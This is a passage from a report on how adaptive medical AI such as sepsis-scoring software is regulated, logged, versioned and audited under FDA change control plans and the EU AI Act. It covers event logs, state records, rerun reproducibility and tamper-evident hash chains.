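These limits all concern groups of patients, so none of them would have kept the March patient's score stable. In a list of questions more relevant to her case, the FDA asks makers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model, and whether they plan to tell users if the results differ in a clinically important way. Makers are free to answer no. The sepsis company could reasonably answer yes for patients still in hospital, since a changed score might affect their treatment.

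### The records a plan creates

The company has to keep the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA with a new submission. The agency doesn't see most of this evidence unless it inspects the company or asks for it.

| Record | Where the company puts it |
|---|---|
| The plan, with a title and version number | The marketing submission; the FDA's authorisation letter cites both |
| Data, test results and failures for each version | Quality-system files |
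| The reasons why a change fits the plan, and its approval | Quality-system files |
| Current performance, changes made and version history | Labelling |
| Planned changes, test methods and pass marks | The public summary of the FDA's decision |
| A summary of all changes made so far | The next marketing submission |

Frequent updates make labelling a burden. The FDA wants labels to reflect the current version at each site, and each new version also needs a new unique device identifier, the code regulators use to track devices. On a literal reading, weekly retraining at four hospitals would require 208 identifiers a year, compared with 16 under the quarterly plan.

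The quality system is the set of procedures a maker uses to control design, production and complaints. The FDA's rules for it changed on 2 February 2026. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that they now incorporate the international standard ISO 13485:2016 and add some FDA-specific requirements. The FDA regards the new requirements as substantially similar to the old ones, so the company will mostly have to rename and reorganise its files. For example, the device master record in the old rules corresponds broadly to the medical device file in the ISO standard.

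The standard is harder to apply to software that changes itself, because the maker must review, verify and approve design changes before implementing them, and validate those that need it. A named person can do this four times a year for each hospital, but not each time the software moves its threshold from 50 to 51. The company would therefore have to argue that it approved all eleven settings in advance. Ropes & Gray observes that the guidance does not explain how the design control rules apply to changes under a plan.

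The standard also requires makers to validate the software they use in their quality system. This requirement probably covers an automatic test suite that decides whether a retrained model passes. An investigator would therefore want to know which versions of the test suite and the model were running.

### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a change control plan so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. Almarie and colleagues counted 28 plans among the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

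These figures are difficult to reconcile. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review with data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. Adding Almarie's 28 for 2024 gives at least 50 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three. Poor public data may be part of the explanation. The radiology review had to resolve contradictions between the FDA's database and the device summaries for 9 of the 34 devices. The true share of devices with a plan is probably between one in twenty and one in six, and all three studies found that most devices have none.

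The public descriptions of the plans are incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans and a modification protocol for 83%, but an impact assessment for only 72%. About three quarters described how the maker would notify users. Of these, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% relied on writing to users directly. A nurse may well miss a change that appears only in a revised instruction leaflet.

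The radiology review found no public information on continuous performance monitoring or on how much the data must drift before the maker retrains the software. The confidential plans may contain it, since companies can withhold trade secrets from the public summaries. A hospital that wants to know when its software will change would therefore have to ask for these details in its contract.

At least one company has used its plan for a substantial update. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The protocol also required comparing it with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that the update was not worse for any of them. The company used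 both comparisons that protect against bio-creep. It also kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

### Changing a device in the EU

EU device law has no equivalent procedure yet. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the sepsis company has to inform its notified body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. The notified body then decides whether it needs to do further checks. For devices with their own certificate for the technical documentation, mainly those in the highest risk class, the notified body must also approve changes in advance if they could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

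The AI Act uses a different test, substantial modification, which has no direct counterpart in device law according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The official guidance on significant changes to devices, MDCG 2020-3, covers only older devices that remain on sale under transitional rules. The same retraining could therefore be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act and still need the notified body's approval under device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) says that the cost and paperwork of changes often lead makers to sell static models.

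In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the device regulations. A maker would submit its plan with the device application and could then make the listed changes without a new authorisation. The proposal would also create regulatory sandboxes, where makers and authorities could test adaptive software together for a limited time.

The proposal was not yet law in late August 2026. A committee of the European Parliament had published a draft report with amendments, and negotiations were continuing. The proposal could still be delayed, undergo major revision or fail. A company planning a product for 2028 would be unwise to rely on it.

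Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome change control plans but consider them insufficient. A maker can list only the changes it anticipates, so the plans don't cover models that learn in an open-ended way or assistants that look up information in databases that keep changing. They add that in the United States, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. They want EU guidance on the evidence and monitoring a plan needs, and on which changes outside the plan should trigger a reassessment.

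The criticism of the limits is accurate, but the limits may not be a fault. The draft sepsis plan works because the company can say beforehand what would count as a bad version. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a system whose tasks and data sources may change in any direction, so a broader plan would authorise changes that no one can check.

### Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea

The FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published joint principles on change control plans in 2023. The principles call for clearly defined planned changes that the maker can verify. Canada's regulator included such plans in its 2025 guidance on licence applications for machine learning devices. Britain's regulator has said it intends to put them into device law.

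Japan has had a comparable scheme since 2020. Once the authorities confirm a maker's plan for future improvements, the maker only has to notify them before making a change the plan covers. South Korea has regulated digital devices under a separate statute, the Digital Medical Products Act, since January 2025.

The sepsis company could base its applications in several countries on the same draft, but each authority might require different limits. Two hospitals could then run software with the same name under different plans, one allowing a loss of two points and the other only one. The record for each version should therefore identify the plan and edition under which the company released it.

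## Choosing what the system logs

Under a change control plan, the sepsis company keeps a file on every version of its software, but that file does not identify the patients a version scored or the results they got. The event log records that information. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep such a log, and it lets the provider decide most of what the log contains.

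### What Article 12 requires

The current text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Because this wording describes a capability, software delivered to the hospital with logging switched off might literally comply. There would then be no logs to keep under Articles 19 and 26. An authority would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the purposes listed later in the article. To be safe, the company can switch logging on before delivery and have the software record any attempt to switch it off.

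Because the requirement covers the system's lifetime, the log has to continue from one version to the next, even if the software changes every week. An installer should therefore not delete the old log along with the old weights.

The article requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and lists three uses for the log. The log must help identify situations that may cause the system to present a risk or lead to a substantial modification. It must support the provider's post-market monitoring. The sepsis company, for example, might compare scores with later diagnoses. It must also help the deployer monitor the system in operation. A hospital could count the alerts that nobody opened within half an hour.

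The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Their logs must cover at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Sepsis software has no equivalent list. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the Act, explains that the provider has to work out what to record from the risk assessment and the intended purpose.

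This is reasonable because a single list for sepsis warnings, exam marking and job applications would be either very long or very vague. Even the biometric list would not be enough for a system that learns, because it omits the version of the matching software. An investigator could find out which photo and watchlist produced a match, but not which version of the software made it. The list also covers input data only where the search led to a match. That protects the privacy of passers-by, but it leaves no image for checking whether an earlier version missed someone.

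### What counts as an event

The Act does not define "event". CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, defines it as any change of state or circumstances over time, and includes expected changes that do not happen. At least five kinds of event matter when a system learns:

| Event | Example | Why an investigator would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A patient scores 41 and triggers no alert | It shows what the system did |
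| Weight update | This week's version replaces last week's | It shows which version scored her |
| Changed threshold | The software moves its alert threshold from 50 to 51 | The same score can now lead to a different action |
| New memory | An assistant notes that a patient's pulse is always fast | The advice can change while the weights stay the same |
| Failed test | The company rejects this week's version | The old version stays in use longer than planned |

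All five fit the draft's definition, although its examples are closer to ordinary computing, such as changes in sensor readings, accuracy, processor use, security status and data quality. The draft also mentions changes in the state of the AI system, which presumably include new weights and new memories.

The failed test is the least obvious case. It counts as an event under the definition because the hospital expected an update on Monday and did not get one, even though the rejected version never reaches the hospital. One missed update is probably harmless, but after four in a row the hospital is running a model that is a month out of date, perhaps during a flu season that has changed the mix of patients.

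Unattended learning makes the log longer but still manageable. If the software adjusted its weights after scoring each patient, every score would need a second entry for the adjustment, which would double the log to 2.92 million entries a year.

### Does the learning step belong in the log?

Article 12 doesn't mention retraining, weights or versions. The company could therefore argue that it has to log only what the software does on the ward, especially as it retrains the software on its own computers.

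The purposes of the log suggest that it should record updates to the system. The log must be able to record events relevant to situations that may result in a substantial modification. Nobody can judge whether a retrained version is a substantial modification without knowing that an update took place, which procedure produced it and how the new version performed. The company also needs a record of updates for monitoring. If its software catches fewer sepsis cases in April, the company has to know which versions were running that month before it can tell a bad update from a change in the patients.

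Pre-determined changes don't count as substantial modifications, but this exemption covers the company's weekly retraining only if the updates stay within the plan, and the company needs a record to show that they did. Article 12 also refers to situations that "may" result in a substantial modification, which includes updates that turn out to be harmless.

At a minimum, the log should record when each hospital server switches to a new version, with an identifier for finding that version's test reports in the technical documentation. The documentation already has to describe relevant changes, so copying the full reports into the log would duplicate work. But the documentation would not normally show when each server switched, and an investigator needs that time to connect a patient's score with the right report.

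CEN's draft supports this conclusion, though its wording suits locked models better. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. The version that scored the March patient was not the version the company first sold. If the definition refers to the exact weights first sold, every retrained version fails it, including those that Article 43(4) permits.

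It makes more sense to treat the plan for pre-determined changes as part of the version placed on the market. The logs would then need an entry for every update between the original and the March version, to show that each one was permitted.

### Two unfinished standards

Two standards are meant to give providers more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how to build logging into AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 applies that work to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, traces this division to a 1991 agreement under which the European and international bodies avoid writing the same standard twice. Only the European standard includes the mapping to the Act that can give a company the presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the Official Journal (European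 Commission, *General FAQ*).

The international standard makes risk the main criterion for choosing which events to log. The 2025 draft, which CEN circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, requires the provider to explain in its technical documentation how it decided which events were relevant. The provider must also justify the accuracy of its timestamps and specify what the system does if the log's memory fills up. Typical log entries contain a time, a source, an event code, the recorded data and a severity level.

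Much of the required content concerns errors. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technical association, lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with context such as times and component identifiers. These details help when software crashes, but they would not help much with the March patient, because the software worked normally in both March and June. Model drift and the logging of model development for audits, two of the triggers in the draft's contents list, are more useful here.

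The European draft adds levels of traceability. The provider checks the hazardous situations it has identified against a table to find which extra requirements apply. Under the first row, if irreversible harm is possible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Sepsis can kill, so the company would have to meet this requirement.

The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log and another on events that indicate potential substantial modifications. A company could prepare for the second clause now with the five-step method in the guide by aai-institute. The provider defines the system's purpose, conditions of use and planned changes, and identifies situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification. It then establishes the conditions under which it validated the system, decides what to log for each situation,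 and builds the logging and reporting. For the sepsis software, part of the result might look like this:

| Situation | What the company validated | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital lowers the alert threshold to 40 | Thresholds from 45 to 55 | Old and new value, time, user |
| Staff use the software on a child | Adults only | Age group with every score |
| A retrained version misses more sepsis cases | At least 75% of cases caught | Version and test result |
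| The laboratory starts sending a different measurement | A fixed list of inputs | Name and unit of each input received |

The company can use these events to decide when to check for a substantial modification, but none of them proves that one has taken place. The guide also recommends asking the developers whether existing logs already capture an event, and weighing the cost of a new log against its benefit. For example, the age group is probably already in the patient record, so logging it takes very little extra work.

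Neither standard appears to be finished. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026, and in mid-November DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a project under *Artificial intelligence*. The European standard went out for comment as a draft on 28 May 2026 and is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027.

The Commission cited the quality management standard EN 18286 about three months after it was published. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. If the logging standard took as long, companies could rely on it from around the end of August 2027, which would leave providers of Annex III systems three months before their duties start.

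To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final vote after a positive consultation, and to address the comments in the next edition. If the logging draft skips the vote, its awkward phrase about the version placed on the market could remain in the first edition even if commenters objected to it.

A company now has to buy the European draft to read all of it. Prices start at €90.50, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The free preview ends partway through the table of traceability levels, before most of the clauses that matter for adaptive systems, including the one on potential substantial modifications.

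### Two sample log entries

The two entries below don't exactly follow either standard. They assume the March patient arrived on Tuesday 6 March 2029, the day after the weekly update.

**Entry for the score**

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | H1-S-064382 | Makes missing entries noticeable |
| Time of event | 2029-03-06T14:07:31+01:00 | Places the score in sequence; the last part is the time zone |
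| Source | Scoring service, hospital 1, server 2 | Distinguishes machines that may run different versions |
| Event type | Score | Allows staff to search by type |
| Patient | Code P-20931 | Leads to her record but keeps her name out of the log |
| Inputs | Reference to a stored copy of every value used, with the time of each | Allows an engineer to repeat the calculation |
| Model version | H1-2029-W10, fingerprint of the weights | Identifies the saved weights |
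| Settings | Threshold 50, settings file 14 | Explains why 41 raised no alert |
| Output | 41 | Records the score itself |
| Interpretation | No sepsis, no alert | Records what the software did with the score |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint of H1-S-064381 | Helps to expose later tampering |

**Entry for the weekly update**

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | H1-U-0019 | Makes missing updates noticeable |
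| Time of event | 2029-03-05T03:00:12+01:00 | Shows when this server switched |
| Source | Update service, hospital 1, server 2 | Server 1 has an entry of its own |
| Event type | New version installed | Separates updates from scores |
| Versions | H1-2029-W10 replaces H1-2029-W09 | Continues the line back to the original |
| Fingerprint | Code calculated from the new weights | Shows whether the installed weights match the tested ones |
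| Training run | R-2029-0410 | Leads to the program, settings and data used |
| Training data | Hospital 1, records up to 4 March 2029 | Helps to trace a bad batch of data |
| Permission | Weekly retraining, plan edition 2 | Shows why the update needed no new assessment |
| Sepsis cases caught | 81 of 100 (minimum 75) | Shows that the version passed |
| False alerts | 82 of 1,000 other patients (maximum 100) | Shows that the version passed |
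| Changed results | 33 of the 1,100 test cases | Gives the flip rate, here 3% |
| Approval | Release manager, staff number 12 | Identifies who made the decision |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint of H1-U-0018 | Helps to expose later tampering |

The version number connects the two entries, so an investigator can trace the patient's score of 41 to version W10, then to the training run and its data. Later events get their own entries. If a nurse opens the score at 14:20, for example, the software adds an entry that refers to H1-S-064382 and leaves the original unchanged.

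A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file or an entry. Changing even one weight changes the code. Somebody may attach a version number to the wrong file, so the software should calculate the fingerprint from the weights it has loaded. This partly makes up for the Act's lack of a method for attesting which version was running.

Fingerprints also help reveal changes to the log. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs in its list of checks for assessors. If someone changes the March score from 41 to 51, the entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next entry. Someone with full access could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the company and the hospital should each save a copy of the latest fingerprint every day.

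### How logs fail

The international draft's list of typical entry contents does not mention the model version, so a company that copied the list might leave it out. Suppose it did, and the hospital's server was down for maintenance on Monday, so the update arrived on Wednesday. Version W09 would have scored the patient on Tuesday. An engineer who relied on the company's release calendar would run the patient's data through W10 and might get 46. The engineer could easily conclude that somebody had altered the data, when the only mistake was using the wrong version.

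Clocks that disagree can make a log misleading. If an update goes live at 14:00 and the scoring server's clock is ten minutes slow, a score from 14:05 is logged at 13:55, and an investigator going by the times would attribute it to the old version. Recording the version with every score prevents this error. But if a laboratory's clock is three minutes slow, a blood result that arrived just after a score can appear to have arrived just before it. Each entry should therefore also list the values the software used, so that nobody has to infer them from the times.

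Timestamps also need a time zone, because when European clocks go back in October, 02:30 occurs twice in one night, and a log without time zones cannot show which 02:30 entry came first. The international draft recommends a standard time format and, where technically feasible, entries in the order of events. Numbering the entries on each server helps preserve that order even when someone corrects the clock.

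A log can also become too large to search easily. If the company's software scored 1,000 patients in each of the four hospitals every 15 minutes, as often as Epic's model does, it would produce about 140 million entries a year (4 × 1,000 × 96 × 365). At one kilobyte each, the entries would take up only 140 gigabytes and be cheap to store, but there would be too many for a person to read by hand.

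It is better to keep all the scores, indexed by patient, version and date, than to filter them by severity. A log that kept only alerts and errors would leave out every patient whose sepsis the software missed. The March patient's entry, for example, would have had the lowest severity because the software classified her as not having sepsis. Updates should have their own list, since even the smaller log has only one update for about every 7,000 scores.

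Finally, the company may have chosen which events to log for an earlier version of the system. To save space, it might log only the six inputs that most influenced the score at launch. These don't include whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test, a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected. After six months of retraining, the model has learned that patients with such an order are more likely to have sepsis, and the order alone adds 12 points to the score. The log still contains only the original six inputs, so nobody can use it to explain why two patients with the same readings scored 41 and 53.

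The international draft says in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the relevance of an event can change over time. It adds that it is often unclear whether AI systems can adapt their own logging or a person has to do it. The European draft describes logs as recording events according to pre-defined criteria. This is compatible with continually reassessing what to log only if the company can revise the criteria during the system's life.

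For the sepsis software, a sensible rule would be to check the list of logged inputs whenever a new version passes its tests. The software could add an input automatically once its influence exceeds a set level. Removing one should require a person's approval, because an automatic rule designed to save space could discard information an investigator needs later. If the company adds the lactate order to the log in September, the entries from March will still lack it, so the log should also record when each field was added.

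## Saving enough of the system to reconstruct a past decision

The log links the March patient's score of 41 to version W10 and preserves the input values W10 used, but it doesn't show how W10 calculated the score from them. A doctor reviewing the case might ask whether a slightly higher white-cell count would have triggered an alert, or whether the software had come to give fever too little importance. To find out, an engineer has to change one input at a time and repeat the calculation with W10's weights. By early June, the hospital's server has replaced those weights about a dozen times.

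Without the weights, the engineer could train a stand-in model on the roughly 7,000 scores in that week's log. The stand-in would probably imitate W10 well for common patients but less well for unusual ones, and a patient whose sepsis the software missed may well be unusual. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats findings from such stand-ins as weaker evidence and lists measuring their uncertainty as an unsolved problem.

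### What a state record has to contain

Rerunning a decision takes less information than repeating the learning that led to it. The last three rows of the table matter mainly for repeating the learning.

| Part of the state | Sepsis example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The W10 file | Nobody can rerun the version |
| Code and its environment | The program that fills in missing blood tests, library versions, processor type | The old weights may receive differently prepared inputs |
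| Settings | Alert threshold of 50 | The score is known but not the action |
| Memory | An assistant's note that the patient's pulse is always fast | The same question gets another answer |
| Document index | The edition of the treatment guideline that the software searched | The rerun uses newer advice |
| Upstream model | The exact version of a rented language model | The rerun tests somebody else's update |
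| Training data and their order | Hospital 1's records up to 4 March, in the sequence used | Nobody can repeat the training or find a bad batch |
| Random seeds | The starting number for shuffling the records | The shuffle comes out differently |
| Working state of the training program | Running averages, current learning rate, position in the data | Training resumed from this point takes another path |

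A random seed is the number from which a computer generates a random-looking sequence, so the same generator and seed produce the same sequence. The training method's working state is easy to overlook. AdamW, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to set the size of the next adjustment. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore treats a saved copy of the weights alone as insufficient for repeating training.

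The list of things to save is longer for language models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide based on its own experiments, includes the exact bytes of the prompt, the driver versions, the number and layout of the processors, the contents of the cache and the other requests in the same batch. Servers often process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect how the computer rounds its calculations, so an exact rerun might depend on who else was using the system at the time of the original decision. According to the guide, saving everything on the list doesn't guarantee an exact rerun, but it helps an engineer find out why a rerun failed.

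Reconstructing a decision also requires the exact inputs that the system received. If the laboratory corrects the March patient's blood result two days later, a rerun that fetches her data from the hospital's database will use a value that W10 never received, so the engineer has to use the copy that the log refers to.

Even if the company saved no record of the system's state, parts of that state may survive elsewhere. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of traces for criminal investigators, lists places to look, including intermediate copies saved during training, the base model the developer started from, backups, version control history, and the usage logs of rented hardware. These could be enough to rebuild W10, but a company can hardly rely on them.

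### Full copies or a starting copy with every change

The simplest method is to save a full copy at each update:

1. Before a new version goes live, the company packs its weights, code, settings and other parts together.
2. It calculates the package's fingerprint and writes it in the log.
3. Years later, an engineer retrieves the package and checks that the fingerprint still matches.
4. The engineer runs the patient's stored inputs. If the result is 41, the engineer can start changing inputs.

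The alternative is to save one starting copy and every later change, and to replay the changes when somebody asks:

1. The company saves a complete starting copy, including the training program's working state.
2. For each update, it records which cases the program used, in what order, and with what seed and learning rate. It also keeps the cases.
3. An engineer loads the starting copy and repeats every update up to the moment in question.
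4. The engineer compares the fingerprint of the result with the one logged at the time, and only then runs the patient's inputs.

Abdullah X (2025) built a system of this second kind in *Unlearning at Scale*. It writes a 32-byte record for each small batch of training examples and keeps a separate list of the examples in order. Replaying the training of a language model reproduced all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model exactly, along with the state of the training method. The replay worked only because the original run had recorded everything, which nobody can do afterwards, and because the software and processor stayed the same. It also needs the original training examples, so if a hospital has to delete one patient's data, the replay no longer reproduces the model exactly.

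Storage costs depend much more on the size of the model and the number of copies than on anything else:

| What the company saves | One copy | Copies a year | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model, weekly at four hospitals | 50 MB | 208 | About 10 GB |
| Sepsis model, after every score | 50 MB | 1.46 million | 73 TB |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters, hourly | 14 GB | 8,760 | About 123 TB |
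| Add-on layers for that language model, hourly | 50 MB | 8,760 | 438 GB |

A language model's 7 billion parameters, or weights, take up 14 GB at two bytes each. Add-on layers are much smaller because the developer leaves the large model unchanged and trains only a small set of extra weights. The company then needs one 14 GB copy of the large model in addition to the hourly files. Saving the working state takes more space. If AdamW's two averages for each weight take four bytes each, a full copy of the language model grows from 14 GB to 70 GB, and hourly copies take up about 613 TB a year.

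For weekly gated updates, saving full copies is better because ten gigabytes fit on a memory stick and the engineer does not have to repeat any training.

A system that updates unattended after every score needs snapshots combined with replay. Nightly copies for all four hospitals take 73 GB a year, or about 220 GB with the running averages. The 1.46 million records of the updates between copies, at 32 bytes each, take only 47 MB, not counting the list of cases and the cases themselves. An engineer would then replay at most one day's 1,000 updates. In experiments by Xia and colleagues on a language model with 7 billion parameters, loading a saved copy took about a tenth of a second and replaying one training step took about 3.6 seconds. A thousand such steps would take about an hour, and the much smaller sepsis model should take far less time.

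### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which the computer rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, split long sums among thousands of small units, and different types of GPU combine the parts in different orders.

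For the sepsis score, such differences would usually be harmless, perhaps changing 41 to 41.0001. They matter more in generated text, because each word influences the words that follow. Yuan and colleagues show a model choosing between "know" and "have" as the next word. In one run "know" was more likely, at 49.75% to 43.91%. In another "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that point on.

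Yuan and colleagues ran the same models with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always with the model set to choose the most likely next word. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed the variation on that test.

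Changes in software have similar effects. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, replacing a component that performs part of the calculation with a mathematically equivalent one changed the text of 39% to 55% of answers, depending on the model. Repeating the run with the same component changed fewer than 1%. Turning on a cache that reuses earlier calculations changed 30% to 52%. In a separate test of the cache on school mathematics questions, average accuracy hardly moved, but 1.1% to 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. An investigator therefore can't use stable average accuracy as evidence that a particular answer stayed the same.

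Sometimes a rerun gives a different answer simply because the prompt has changed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared answers from different processors and found that one model's standard prompt contained the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed, and this alone could make up to 37.6% of answers diverge. An investigator who reruns a March prompt in June could easily mistake the effect of the new date for a hardware fault or tampering. Saving the complete prompt, including the text that software adds to it, prevents this.

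Repeating training is less reliable than repeating a single answer because small differences can accumulate over thousands of steps. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) reports on a program that learned to choose investments. Repeated training with the same settings, seed and processor gave results from −5.1% to +33.5% on the validation measure. The seed fixed the starting weights but not the order of the arithmetic. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model.

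*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which regards much of the supposed irreproducibility as a manageable engineering problem, and a study that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. The disagreement is partly about which machines the claim of reproducibility covers. With the right settings, training can be repeatable on one platform with one release of the software, but the makers of PyTorch, a widely used training library, do not guarantee identical results across releases or types of processor. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced all 2,100 training steps they tested, using matching equipment. The recording this required made training their 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower.

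Getting identical results on different machines costs more. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters using operations that always round in the same order, whether on a laptop or in a data centre. Training cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software. For running a finished model, Cooper and colleagues got identical results on three generations of GPU in the layers that do most of the calculation. Their method was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier one by Yuan and colleagues.

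The sepsis company could specify in advance that a rerun must give the same classification and a score within 0.1 of the original, since it probably does not need a bit-for-bit match. On the day it saves each version, it could also restore the copy on another machine and rerun a few hundred cases. If the test fails, the company can still fix the copy, but an engineer who discovers the problem in 2031 may be unable to buy the required processor.

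### Making altered records noticeable

A saved copy is weak evidence if somebody could have replaced it after the patient was harmed. The company can link its state records by fingerprints, as it does its log entries, to form a hash chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that starts from a fixed value and uses SHA-256, a standard fingerprint function.

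In a toy example of a chain, each record holds how many of 100 sepsis cases a version caught. The record's code is the last two digits of the sum of that number and three times the previous code. The first record uses 05 as the previous code.

| Version | Cases caught | Code | Code after someone changes 72 to 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W16 | 79 | 94 | 94 |
| W17 | 72 | 54 | 59 |
| W18 | 80 | 42 | 57 |

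W17's result of 72 was below the minimum of 75, so the company should never have released it. If an employee later changes the 72 to 77, the record no longer matches its stored code, 54. Even if the employee recalculates the later codes, a hospital that saved the final code, 42, can still detect the change. With two-digit codes, a forger could look for a different record with the same code, but this is practically impossible with SHA-256. In a real state record, the chained entry would also contain the fingerprint of the saved weights.

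A chain alone does not reveal that records are missing from its end. If the employee deletes W18, the records for W16 and W17 still fit together. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its log. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, keeps the chain's length and latest fingerprint in a separate file, but on the same machine, where an intruder may be able to change both the chain and the file. *Mandato* (2026) describes a better remedy, in which an outside party regularly seals and timestamps a fingerprint of the latest batch of records.

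That fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree. The software calculates a fingerprint for each record, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint remains at the top. To show that one record belongs to the tree, the company needs to disclose only one neighbouring fingerprint at each level, so the other patients' records stay private. For a year of 1.46 million scores, the proof consists of 21 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or less than 1 KB. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which the proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 KB.

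None of these methods can correct a record that was false from the start. If the company originally wrote 77, the chain will preserve that number.

### Checking how a model was trained

Researchers have tried to catch false records by repeating parts of training. In the scheme by Xia and colleagues, a client hires a company to train a model and wants to know whether the company followed the agreed procedure. The company records every step, regularly saves the complete state and seals the whole record. An auditor chooses which steps to check only after the record is sealed, so the company cannot prepare those steps specially. The auditor loads the nearest saved state, repeats training up to the chosen step and compares the results.

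In one test, the team planted three faults in a run of 100 steps. The auditing program drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth. According to the record for that step, the weights had not changed, but the replay showed that they had. The program stopped there. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

Random checks can easily miss rare faults. If one of 200 steps is false and the auditor checks ten at random, the chance of checking the false one is 5%. If ten steps are false, the chance of checking at least one of them is 41%. The team tried to improve the odds by checking more of the steps with unusual figures. This cut audit time by 49% to 67% for some runs with a wrong learning rate. When the trainer had skipped updates, however, the figures looked normal and the audit took 38% longer. The team also used its knowledge of where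 the faults were to decide how many steps to check, and a real auditor would not have that knowledge.

Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to share the work of checking every training step. They published the training data, a fingerprint for each step and a copy of the model every 100 steps, and anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer. If all the replayed steps match their fingerprints, the declared data and procedure produced the weights. Checking every step would reveal a handful of secret training examples that random checks could miss. The team works for Gensyn, which owns the software library behind the method, but the published material lets outsiders test the claim. The sepsis company could not publish its patients' records, so only an auditor with access to them could replay its training steps.

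Such checks show whether the company followed its procedure, not whether the procedure or the data were sound. If a faulty data feed in April mislabelled sepsis patients as healthy, an accurate replay would reproduce the same bad weights. Xia and colleagues add that a passed audit covers only the steps it checked and does not establish the quality of the final model.

### Copies that diverge and agents that remember

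Because the four hospitals' copies diverge, each state record should name the parent version as well as the site. If a copy learns on the hospital's own server, the company may not receive the changed weights unless the software sends them back, so the contract should specify who saves them.

Comparing copies that have diverged can also help an investigator. An engineer could run the March patient's data through all four versions in use that week. If the first hospital's copy scores her at 41 and the other three score her above 50, the likely cause is that hospital's training data. If all four score her at about 40, the cause is more likely to be in the shared design. The comparison is not conclusive, because hospitals may code the same laboratory test differently.

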